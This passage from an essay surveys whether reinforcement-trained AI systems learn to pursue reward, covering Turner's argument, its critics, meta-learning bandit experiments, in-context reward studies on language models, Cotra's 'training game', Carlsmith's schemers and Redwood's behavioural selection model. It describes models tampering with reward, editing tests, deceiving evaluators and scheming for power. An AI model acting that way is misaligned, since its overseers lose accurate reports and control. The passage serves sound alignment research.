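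Turner's answer to arguments of this type is that training selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, then training for reward is equally training for reaching the goal. If the goal is also the only red object around, it is equally training for reaching red objects. (He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.)

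This argument rebuts the view that high reward by itself implies a desire for reward, but it doesn't address Christiano's argument, which is about cases where reward and task differ during training and the policy can notice. How much reward and task differ in practice depends on how many mistakes the grader makes, how predictable those mistakes are, and whether the policy's own samples ever exploit them. Another commenter took the intermediate position that if reward and task go together in the first few examples, the agent could come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which.

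### Behaviour the policy has not tried

A policy can miss enormous rewards, as the bandit policy did with its third arm. In the comments, Turner imagines a glitch that would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, a million units of reward for one exact sequence of 300 actions. Even if AlphaStar chose each correct action with probability 0.9, it would complete the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

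A reward button might be much easier to find, and the AI could hit it by accident while exploring early in training. Turner answers that engineers should keep the button away from the AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. The premise therefore depends partly on how engineers set up training, and keeping the reward out of reach will be harder with a coding model that can edit the tests that determine its reward. One commenter pointed to Agent57, a DeepMind system designed to explore games thoroughly, and predicted that an agent of that kind would press the button once it figured out how.

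A policy might press a reward button even if it has never pressed one before. A well-trained robot can bin kinds of trash it has never seen, because its training generalizes to new objects. If training had also given the robot a general aim of getting reward, it could press the button as soon as it understood that doing so gives reward. The lack of earlier presses rules out only a habit of pressing, so Turner has to rely on his other premises to rule out the aim.

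**Convergence theorems.** For some reinforcement learning algorithms, mathematicians have proved that the policy eventually becomes optimal for the reward function. One such algorithm is value iteration. It keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state and recalculates the entries over and over:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. A large reward raises the value of neighbouring states, then of their neighbours, and eventually of distant states. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose it is 200 steps away and gives a reward of 1,000, while staying at home gives 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying home is worth 100 and the journey is worth about 134, even if the agent earns nothing along the way, so the algorithm will send the agent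 abroad for a drug it has never tried.

Value iteration can do this because it starts with a full description of every action's consequences. Versions that learn from experience generally need the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent that did so in the real world would soon kill itself, so Turner says the theorems don't apply "even a little—even in spirit". That seems too strong for some kinds of training. A game-playing agent can die thousands of times without harm, and a language model can sample thousands of answers to one question, so training may cover parts of the environment very thoroughly. Still, the theorems guarantee only that the policy takes the best-rewarded actions. They don't show whether a neural network does so because it wants reward, or what it will do outside its training distribution.

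AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions that maximize expected future reward. It can plan to seize its reward button without ever having pressed it. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and then control its own reward signal forever, unless it had something like a constant reward function. But AIXI pursues reward because Hutter wrote reward maximization into its rule for choosing actions. It doesn't show that training would put such a rule into a network that began without one, and Turner knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit.

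Many practical systems fall between AIXI and a policy that just reacts. Some plan by searching through possible moves and evaluating the resulting positions with a neural network. Turner doesn't expect these to become reward optimizers either, but he suspects the answer depends on how much of a system's computation is search done while acting. If so, his conclusion is less secure for systems that plan more as they act.

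### Which thoughts come first

In 2022 Turner considered why an agent early in training wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it", and have that thought reinforced. He answered by asking why an agent in a blue room wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it". An untrained network has no more reason to think about reward than about the wall. By the time it can understand reward, it will have learned to care about other things. People seem to develop in this order too, since they come to value friends and happiness long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

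Turner withdrew this argument in 2025. He had been picturing a robot that learns from scratch, and he hadn't understood that pretraining gives a language model the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. He had admitted in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse pretrained models. By his own reasoning, if thoughts about reward appear in the model's first samples and help produce rewarded answers, the updates will strengthen those thoughts. He now says that reinforcement learning from human feedback may well have this effect.

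The withdrawal affects the other premises. In the pizza example, the conclusion depends on what the diner is thinking, and Turner could assume that the thoughts were about friends and food. With a language model, researchers have to find out what it is thinking about. A model that often reasons about what the grader will accept is closer to the diner who thinks about reward circuitry.

Turner gives two further reasons why he thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. First, pretraining text contains the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI may act out that stereotype. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so developers who wanted a model to prioritize reward could probably make it do so. They could instruct it to, or they could generate answers with an instruction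 to optimize numerical reward and then train the model on those answers with the instruction removed.

He still predicts that nobody will see a reward optimizer emerge "spontaneously". To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a credible demonstration of a system that, across diverse tasks, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

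A second forecast, about the cause, requires a demonstration like this plus evidence that the model was not imitating stories about AI, such as a replication with a model trained on no text about AI.

The condition about influencing the signal makes Turner's main forecast narrower than the worry. A model that chose every action because it expected the grader to approve would not count if it never tampered with the grader. Turner acknowledges that this kind of reward optimization is possible and that nobody knows how to test for it reliably. His forecast could therefore be correct even if such models exist.

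### Why an agent might avoid the button

Suppose the robot has come to care about putting trash away and can predict its own training. It can see that pressing the button would gradually make it care about the button, and that it would then put away less trash, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks that most goals would give an agent the same reason to avoid the button, because an agent that stops caring about a goal usually stops achieving it. He suggests that this is why most people don't seek out direct stimulation of their reward system, which would make them stop caring about things like their dogs.

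This protection requires an agent that cares about outcomes and can foresee how training will change it, and the agent must reach that stage before training has made it care much about reward. A robot with only a collection of trash-handling habits would not be protected. Foresight does not always protect people either, since some take addictive drugs knowing what will probably happen.

The button example also makes avoidance look easier than it usually is, because the robot can keep its values by declining one conspicuous action. In ordinary training, the grader scores every answer and the policy can't opt out of the update. If the policy cares about something the grader penalizes, refusing to think about reward won't protect that value. The same wish to preserve its values that keeps the robot away from the button could therefore turn a language model into an instrumental reward-seeker.

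### The comparison with people

Turner relies on human examples throughout, but he also regards people as the strongest remaining evidence against him. Some people seem to care a great deal about reward for its own sake, many care about it a little, and people are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant ways. In a footnote, he considers a choice between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, most people would then fit his definition of a reward optimizer, at least when choosing about pizza. Turner doubts that pleasure and the brain's learning signal are the same thing, but says he doesn't know how they are related.

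Christiano thinks the comparison with humans is weak evidence in either direction. Human brains do much more than search for behaviour that gets high reward, and he suspects that these other processes strongly affect what people want. For example, he doubts that reinforcement learning alone produces people's fear of death or their hopes for their children. If he is right, the fact that most people have goals other than reward doesn't show that a network trained only on reward would have such goals too.

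A later reply, *Two notions of a goal*, accepts that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such but denies that reward merely shapes their dispositions. It distinguishes target states, which an agent tries to bring about, from a success metric, which explains how the agent acquires and revises its target states. On this view, reward is a success metric. One argument for the view is that an agent that keeps learning must keep choosing between using what it knows and trying something new, and it is hard to explain how it chooses well unless something measures success throughout. This argument seems right for animals but is weaker for a policy with frozen weights, unless the policy has learned to keep learning from what it observes.

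### If a reward optimizer appears

Turner thinks the evidence so far, including experiments on reward tampering, supports his prediction that trained systems won't primarily optimize reward. If that prediction turned out to be wrong, how much of the essay's argument would still hold?

The claim that reward is not by definition the goal would still hold if a trained policy turned out to be a reward optimizer. Such a policy would show that training can produce the goal of getting reward, and someone would still have to explain why it did. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably on the forum where it appeared, later stressed that the point is fully compatible with models that seek reward. He thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

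Turner says his claim about reward functions would also stand. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while a reward tells a training procedure how to change a network. His best example is *reward shaping*, in which engineers give extra rewards for intermediate steps. They might reward a robot for moving toward a can because this helps it learn to pick the can up, even though they don't care where the robot stands. Chris van Merwijk, one of Mikulik's collaborators, objected in the comments that people can understand all this and still call the reward function an objective. He thinks the choice of word doesn't change what training does. Turner thinks the word leads people to reason badly.

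Turner's practical advice is less secure. He tells researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and to ask instead how to build good cognition inside the agent. But if training did produce agents that maximize reward, the state of the world at maximum reward would again matter a great deal.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought the advice went too far even if Turner was right about what agents learn. He had already argued for a similar view of training, and he thought fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. He wrote that, in practice, improving the reward function is a very good way to move an agent toward the kind of thinking its developers want, and one of the very few they have. Turner replied that he had little idea how to improve a reward function for that purpose, because nobody knows which rewards produce which kinds of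 thinking.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a post from May 2023, agrees with Turner but narrows his conclusion to the claim that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. It adds that the people who design these methods are trying to build systems that maximize a reward function, subject to some other constraints. Such a designer doesn't need the policy to want reward and will accept habits that score well. But the designer will also abandon REINFORCE or PPO for any method that scores better, including one that lets the policy see its rewards and respond to them as it acts.

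## Policies that take reward as an input

The bandit policy that kept pulling left after the arms swapped had no input from which it could detect the swap. A network that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many bandits can learn to switch arms while its weights stay frozen. Two groups demonstrated this in 2016, both using model-free policy-gradient training, the kind of method Turner later restricted his argument to.

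Two 2016 papers, *RL²* by Duan, Schulman and colleagues and *Learning to reinforcement learn* by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, used *recurrent* networks, which carry a list of numbers (the hidden state) from each step to the next and can therefore remember what happened earlier. In *RL²*, named for using one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another, the network received its last action and the resulting reward at each step. It kept its hidden state through a series of pulls on one bandit, then reset it for a new bandit with different payoffs. *Learning to reinforcement learn* used nearly the same set-up. In both papers, the training algorithm adjusted the weights slowly, over many bandits, to raise the total reward per series.

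### Why the training produces a learner

Suppose a coin toss before each series of ten pulls decides which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. The left arm is the rewarded arm in half of the series, so the updates for and against a fixed preference for it cancel on average. A policy that ignores its past rewards will average 5 out of 10 whichever arm it prefers.

Early in training, after a pull that gives a reward of 1, the network repeats the pull or changes arms more or less at random. Repeating gives another 1 and changing gives 0, so the updates make repetition more likely after a 1. After a 0, they make changing more likely. These updates have the same effect whichever arm is the good one, so they accumulate across series. A policy that has learned both responses averages 9.5 per series, losing half a point on the first pull because it has to guess.

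The same process can teach a network to give up immediate reward for information. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandits with eleven arms and five pulls. One arm gave 5 points and nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward identified the 5-point arm (0.2 meant arm 2). A policy that ignores the eleventh arm and tries the others in turn, staying with the 5-point arm if it finds it, averages 11 points. One that pulls the eleventh arm first averages 0.55 on that pull and then gets four 5s, for a total of 20.55. Policy-gradient training credits the first pull with the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce pulling the eleventh arm, but only once the later pulls have begun to depend on what that arm reveals. The two habits therefore have to develop together. The trained network learned both, pulling the eleventh arm once and then going straight to the 5-point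 arm.

### A swap with frozen weights

Real bandits are noisier than the coin-toss example, so a single 0 may be bad luck. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls, the other does so on 10%, and there is a 10% chance that the arms swap after each pull. The best policy pulls whichever arm is more likely to be the better one. After one reward from left, the chance that left was better is 0.9. Allowing for a swap, the chance that left is better on the next pull is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The table continues the calculation through a swap after the second pull.

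| Pull | Arm | Reward | Chance that left is better on the next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0.46 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.17 |

A single 0 is enough to make the policy change arms. If swaps happened after only 2% of pulls, the chance for left would still be 0.75 after the first 0, and the policy would wait for a second 0 before changing. The policy's weights never change, so the switch comes entirely from its memory of past rewards.

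A trained network can behave almost as if it were using these probabilities to choose its actions, even if it doesn't represent them explicitly. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandits whose payoffs drifted slowly in some series and quickly in others, without telling it which kind it faced. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted to new rewards faster in the quickly drifting series. On ordinary two-armed bandits, it did better than two standard hand-designed algorithms and somewhat worse than the optimal method, the Gittins index. When the researchers removed the reward input but kept the others, performance fell to chance.

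Duan and colleagues got similar results. Over 100 pulls on five arms, their network earned an average reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pulling. Over 500 pulls on 50 arms, it earned only 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. The same kind of network matched the approximation when they trained it to imitate that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning and not from a limit on what the network could represent.

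Training doesn't always produce an inner learner. In a harder task from Wang and colleagues, the network had to work out which of two unfamiliar pictures was rewarded. The successful networks chose correctly from the second attempt onward. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached that level, and the runs differed only in their random starting points.

Some of these networks appear to plan. Wang and colleagues tested a network on a task from neuroscience in which each of two actions usually leads to its own room but sometimes leads to the other one. If an unusual transition leads to a reward, an agent acting from habit repeats the action, while a planner picks the other action because it is the more reliable way back to that room. The network made the same choices as a planner. Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations are possible. A rule such as "after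 a reward in room A, take the action that usually leads to A" would produce the same choices without planning.

### Systems that search over predicted reward

Other systems predict reward or the final outcome as part of their design. Three well-known examples differ in what they predict and in whether they use the prediction to choose actions.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learns chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The program searches through possible continuations and uses that estimate to evaluate the positions where it stops. Because the training reward is the result of the game, the network's estimate of the result is also its estimate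 of the reward.

Its successor MuZero learns its own model instead of using a simulator built from the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the model predicts the immediate reward and the longer-term value at each imagined step, and training fits the reward predictions to the observed rewards. MuZero then picks actions by searching for continuations in which these predictions are high. The designers have thus built in a representation of reward that the system uses to choose its actions.

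Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience, also predicts reward but uses the prediction mainly in training. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the policy learns entirely inside the learned model, from sequences of imagined states and predicted rewards. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) still trains the policy this way, with sequences of 15 steps. When the agent acts, it runs the policy without a search. Dreamer trains its policy on predicted reward where PPO uses real reward, so Turner's argument applies to Dreamer's policy much as it does to any other. One difference is that the policy's input is the model's internal state, which is trained partly to predict reward.

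Turner and his critics disagree even about AlphaZero. He argues that it searches using a learned evaluation, which might track something that correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. His critics reply that search corrects such errors. If the network overrates captures, a shallow search will take a pawn even when that leads to being checkmated, but a search that runs to the end of the game will find the checkmate and leave the pawn alone. On this view, the network approximates a longer calculation that aims at the reward.

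The critics have the stronger argument for deep searches in games with known rules, where the end of the game supplies the true result. MuZero is different because even an unlimited search would add up rewards that its own model predicts. If engineers changed the scoring after training without changing the weights, MuZero would keep planning for the old score. It pursues a learned estimate of reward, and more planning makes it pursue that estimate more exactly but doesn't correct it.

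### Scores in a language model's prompt

A language model can also see its past rewards if the prompt includes them. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked models to attempt the same task many times. Before each attempt, the prompt listed all earlier attempts, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. The weights stayed fixed, and the models received no written criticism.

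One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 produced the solutions, and a second copy with a different prompt scored each step from 0 to 3. After 50 attempts, the method had solved 90% of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49% for independent attempts without the scores. When Song and colleagues replaced every score with 0, performance dropped. They also examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, in another model, Qwen3-32B. In 29% of the heads they examined, attention to an earlier answer correlated with its score.

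These results show that scores can help, but the prompts also included instructions for using them. Some prompts called for an answer unlike the earlier ones, and others called for the best answer the model could give based on the highest-scoring ones. The model may therefore have been following instructions, which is one of the explanations Turner's forecast excludes.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores matter by falsifying or removing them. They ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of coding problems and on simulated science experiments. Depending on the condition, the model saw true scores, reversed scores (so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best), random scores or no scores. It improved in every condition, and its performance was similar across them, though slightly worse with reversed scores than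 with true ones on the coding problems.

In another experiment, six models saw a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each coding problem, and only the scores changed. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 14 improved with true scores and did better with them than with either random or reversed scores. Another 133 improved with true scores but did at least as well with random or reversed ones, and 213 did not improve. Most of the gain seems to come from imitating the earlier attempts. Showing the Qwen model ten attempts without scores raised the share of its answers that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. That share was about 31% when the attempts had true scores and about 27% when all ten were labelled as failures.

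The two studies conflict on whether removing the reward signal hurts performance, and they differ in too many ways to say why. Song and colleagues used larger models and instructions that alternated between exploring and exploiting. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context.

Such training does change behaviour. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea behind RL² to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had up to three attempts at each task, and the update credited actions in the first attempt with a share of the rewards from later ones. In Minesweeper, the trained model succeeded 44% of the time on its first attempt and 74% within three. The best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 52% of the time on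 its first attempt, but only 55% within three. The multi-attempt training had taught the model to use a failed game to win the next one.

However, this model learned from more than just numbers. After each failure it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and it did better when its memory held only these reflections than when it held only the records of its games. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model across several attempts with reflections, and uses the reward from the last attempt as the objective.

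### How many systems are exceptions?

Some of Turner's critics conclude that his argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems. In their view, the systems that matter are those that plan, remember and reason, including language models, regardless of the algorithm that trained them. Restricting the argument to model-free training doesn't help, because even a simple model-free algorithm can produce a network that can itself learn from reward.

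The recurrent networks show that policy-gradient training can produce a policy that represents reward, since their performance depends on an input that carries the reward. Extending this result to most systems that matter needs more support, because the networks learned to use reward under particular conditions. They received it as an input and could retain it, and the best action varied between tasks in a way that could be inferred from past rewards. In the basic set-up for training a language model, the grader scores a finished answer and the model never receives the score as an input. A coding agent that runs tests and reads the results before it submits its work is much closer to the recurrent networks, although test results are only evidence about the reward.

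A policy can respond to reward without having anything like a desire for it. The policy that averages 9.5 out of 10 in the coin-toss example only needs to repeat an action after a reward of 1 and change after a reward of 0. One of the critics notes that engineers who know the solution could replace a trained recurrent network with a one-line rule of this kind. The critics' argument therefore shows that a trained policy can optimize reward, but not that language models generally do.

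### Information about the task, or a goal?

Even if all of these results hold, using an observed reward as information is different from valuing it. In the eleven-armed bandit, a reading of 0.1 is as useful to the network as a reading of 1, because either one leads to four 5s. The network's pursuit of the 5s is harder to explain as only a use of information. But collecting them is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between doing the task and getting the reward.

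The distinction is easier to test if the displayed score is false and the agent knows it. Suppose the trash robot's count appears on a faulty screen that adds 1 whenever something taps it. A robot that values the number on the screen will tap the screen. One that values getting trash into the bin, and uses the number only to check whether it has, will ignore the screen and look in the bin. But a robot that values the reward recorded for training will also ignore the screen, since tapping it adds nothing to the record. To tell these last two apart, the engineers would also have to disconnect the sensor in the lid and tell the robot. The robot that values getting trash into the bin would keep putting it there, while the one that values recorded reward would no longer have a reason to.

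This test doesn't work on the recurrent bandit networks as they stand. If someone reversed the displayed rewards after training, a frozen network would settle on the worse arm, but only because the display had always matched the payoff during training. Engineers could include reversed displays in training, along with a lamp that lights up when the display is reversed. Since the updates would still use the true payoffs, the network would learn to treat a displayed 0 as a sign of a high payoff whenever the lamp was on. It would then be using the display as information, but it could still be pursuing the true payoff.

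The closest experiment on language models is by Kwon and colleagues, who reversed the scores but presented them as genuine. When they labelled the best of ten attempts as the worst, the share of answers that reproduced that attempt fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. This drop would be expected whether the model treats scores as evidence of quality or pursues high scores. If the prompt explained that the scores were reversed, a model using them as evidence should favour the attempts with low numbers, while a model pursuing the displayed number itself would still favour those with high numbers.

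## The argument that training selects for goals, including reward

Some of Turner's critics expect trained policies to pursue reward even if they never receive it as an input. Training keeps whatever earns reward, and they think the policies that earn the most will be the ones that try to get it. They argue first that training favours goal-directed policies, because one goal with flexible means covers more situations than a long list of separate rules. They then argue that training favours reward, or the grader's approval, over other goals. Approval is worth pursuing on every training task, and a policy that pursues it earns more than the alternatives wherever the grader's verdict doesn't match how well the task was done.

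Training could select for policies that have goals even if it doesn't select for policies that pursue reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans make elaborate plans, but hardly anyone plans to maximize the number of copies of their genes.

### Why training might favour goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues for the first step in terms of search. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition is narrower than goal-directedness, since an agent might choose actions for their outcomes without searching explicitly.

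Some tasks don't need search. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time looked ahead through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues think search helps most in varied, branching environments. Without search, training has to find rules that work in every situation the policy will meet, whereas a policy that searches only has to find a good action for its current situation.

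They illustrate this with a small model. Suppose an environment consists of N situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It costs f(x) bits to build a policy that can apply x bits of search to whatever situation it faces. Training spreads the rest of the budget over the N situations as ready-made rules, so the total for each situation is

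(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model predicts the value of x that makes this total largest. For example, suppose the budget is 1,000 bits and each bit of search costs 100 bits to build.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation with rules only (x = 0) | Bits per situation with search only (x = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Rules do better below 100 situations and search does better above that.

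Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that the situations have nothing in common. The trash robot might clean a thousand flats with different floor plans, but the rule "grab the can in front of you" works in all of them. The model also doesn't account for whether gradual updates can produce a policy that searches. They might not, because a partly formed search algorithm may be no more useful than none.

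Their other main argument is about compression. A list of every turn in a long maze takes many bits to write down, while a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. If training favors simple networks, it could produce a policy that can solve any maze even if it trained on only one. But a bias toward fast networks would favor rules over search, because rules are quicker to apply.

Two of the other factors they discuss seem to apply to language models. One is the ability to store intermediate results, which makes long searches possible. A model can do this by writing out its reasoning. The other is learning to predict people. A network that can represent how people pursue goals may be able to reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions.

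In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner says he expects policies early and midway through training to be collections of heuristics, some more sophisticated than others, that different contexts activate, rather than a single line of reasoning about a crisp objective that is active everywhere. The two pictures overlap, because one of the heuristics could be to plan a route to the nearest bin. Researchers have since found signs of planning inside some game-playing agents. The first step is therefore plausible as a tendency that grows with the variety of the training tasks, but it doesn't establish that a policy will have only one goal.

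### Why the goal might not be reward

Training scores a policy's behavior, not its aims. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. In training, its sweeping leaves the floors clean, so it scores well. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will. The robot plans to achieve a goal other than reward.

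If Turner is right that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward, such cases should be common. As long as the trash robot's grader is accurate, a robot that aims to put cans in the bin earns as much reward as one that aims at reward.

The tie can persist even when the training data show which event is rewarded. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent gets a reward when the lamp lights up. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp both press as often as they can, so training favors neither.

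Turner also argues that the inference "we selected for X, so we got something that optimizes X" is invalid, because evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that optimize it. One counterexample refutes a general rule, but it is little evidence of how often the rule fails. Turner concludes only that the selection argument is too weak on its own, and he notes that this would hold even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers.

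To estimate how often the rule fails, it helps to know why evolution produced other goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- **Computation.** A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It is much cheaper for the child to dislike pain.
- **Information.** Early humans had no way to infer from their senses that DNA exists, so their genes would have had to build in that knowledge. Food and pain, by contrast, are easy to detect.
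- **Order of development.** To pursue fitness through food and friends, a creature needs everything it takes to get food and friends, plus an understanding of how they lead to fitness. The simpler goals are therefore likely to develop first.

The first and third reasons could apply to a network trained on reward. A robot that pursues reward has to work out what will earn it, while one whose goal is to put cans in bins can spend all its effort on the cans.

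The comparison is loose, however, and Hubinger and colleagues do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain indirectly, whereas gradient methods adjust every weight in the network. How far people are from pursuing fitness is also debatable. Christiano thinks they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. But very few men donate sperm as often as they can, although doing so would give them many more descendants for little effort. Human motives seem to promote fitness reasonably well in situations like those in which humans evolved, but people miss opportunities that didn't exist then.

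### Why the grader's approval might be favoured

The best-known argument for the second step is a thought experiment. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. The company takes only basic safety precautions. By the end of training, Alex plans well and understands that it is a machine learning model whose evaluators have particular beliefs and blind spots.

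Cotra argues that this training would push Alex to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators and knowingly going against their intentions when that earns more reward. If the evaluators are wrong and Alex knows it, Alex will get more reward by agreeing with them. For instance, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, it would probably have given Alex more reward for hiding what it knew about astronomy. Alex could also put extra effort into the parts of a task that people notice and measure, and less into preventing rare but serious failures that they tend to overlook.

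Straightforward honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training never puts Alex in a situation where it could realize that dishonesty would earn more. More careful evaluators would make fewer mistakes, but Alex would still have an incentive to look for the ones they did make. Cotra thinks Alex would probably play the training game even if the two strategies earned the same reward, but doesn't defend that claim.

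If this is right, varied tasks with imperfect graders will break many of Turner's ties, because two goals tie only if pursuing either one leads to equally rewarded actions throughout training. The table compares three goals that a coding model might have.

| Training task | A working program | Passing tests | The grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program with accurate tests | Full marks | Full marks | Full marks |
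| A program with one wrong test | Loses marks | Full marks | Full marks |
| A program that a person reads and rates | Loses marks if the rater prefers a flashier but broken program | The goal gives no guidance | Full marks |
| An essay | The goal gives no guidance | The goal gives no guidance | Full marks |

The last column generously assumes that the model always predicts the grader correctly. The table also leaves out a broader rival goal, doing what the user intended. That goal applies to essays as well as programs, so varying the tasks won't eliminate it on its own. A model pursuing it loses marks only when the grader makes a mistake. Task variety therefore counts against narrow goals, but the case that training favors seeking the grader's approval over doing what the user intended depends on grading errors that the model can predict.

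Even small errors might be enough if they are everywhere. Lukas Finnveden argued in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on human feedback may almost always do slightly better by reasoning about which action will get the highest rating. Training would then consistently favour that reasoning over pursuing any other goal. Byrnes replied that other factors, such as regularization (a penalty on certain kinds of network), could favour a policy that earns slightly less. A later model of the problem quantifies how large and frequent the errors must be.

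Training can eliminate only a limited number of rival goals. Hubinger and colleagues consider choosing training situations to expose wrong goals. Every wrong goal that is easier for training to reach than the right one must then earn less reward than the right one in at least one situation. If ease of reaching a goal depends only on how many bits it takes to specify, a 20-bit goal has about a million shorter rivals. One well-chosen situation can rule out many of them at once, but the number of rivals grows exponentially with the complexity of the goal.

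### What a pretrained model already knows

The second reason evolution produced other goals was that early humans could not have known about DNA. This doesn't apply to a language model, because pretraining gives it a concept of reward. That is partly why Turner withdrew his claim that thoughts about reward would come too late. Cotra adds that the rest of training gives the model plenty of evidence about its own situation, including the feedback itself, programming tasks about machine learning, and people telling it what it is. She compares Alex to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

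A policy can know what earns reward without aiming at it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on sufficiently diverse tasks would eventually make a policy represent the objective it is trained on, but that this could happen in three ways. The policy's own goal could change until it matches that objective. The policy could keep a different goal and use its knowledge of the objective to avoid being modified. Or its goal could come to refer to that knowledge, so that the policy aims at whatever it believes the objective is.

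*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) points out that advanced models of every type will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. One type can therefore be simpler than another only if its concept is easier to use as a goal. By teaching these concepts, pretraining removes an obstacle to pursuing reward, but also much the same obstacle to pursuing what the developers intended.

Cotra's argument is also about a strategy, not a final motive. She allows that Alex might seek reward either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Carlsmith uses *training-gamers* for models that understand their training and optimize for reward, and *schemers* for those that do so to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. Even if the second step succeeds, it shows only that training favours pursuing reward, whether as an end or as a means.

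### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model*, which covers both Turner's view and those of his critics. It describes an AI in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are any parts of the AI's computation that affect its behaviour, such as goals or habits. The model predicts that a cognitive pattern will tend to survive if it leads the AI to take actions in training that cause that same pattern to influence the AI in deployment.

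To answer the question, they draw a causal graph of what a pattern's actions can lead to. A simplified graph for a coding agent is a single chain:

the agent's code → tests pass → high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed AI → long-term power → whatever that power can achieve

A fuller graph would have branches, since developers also decide which models to deploy based partly on safety tests. A pattern can aim at any point in the graph, and patterns fall into three families depending on where they aim. *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment or something shortly before it, such as reward. *Schemers* aim at something after deployment influence, such as long-term power. *Kludges* combine several aims and habits from earlier in the graph, such as hardcoding answers when a test is wrong and flattering the user when a person gives the rating.

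All three can behave optimally in training. A fitness-seeker gets high reward because it wants reward or something that high reward leads to. A kludge gets high reward if it has a suitable aim or habit for every kind of training task.

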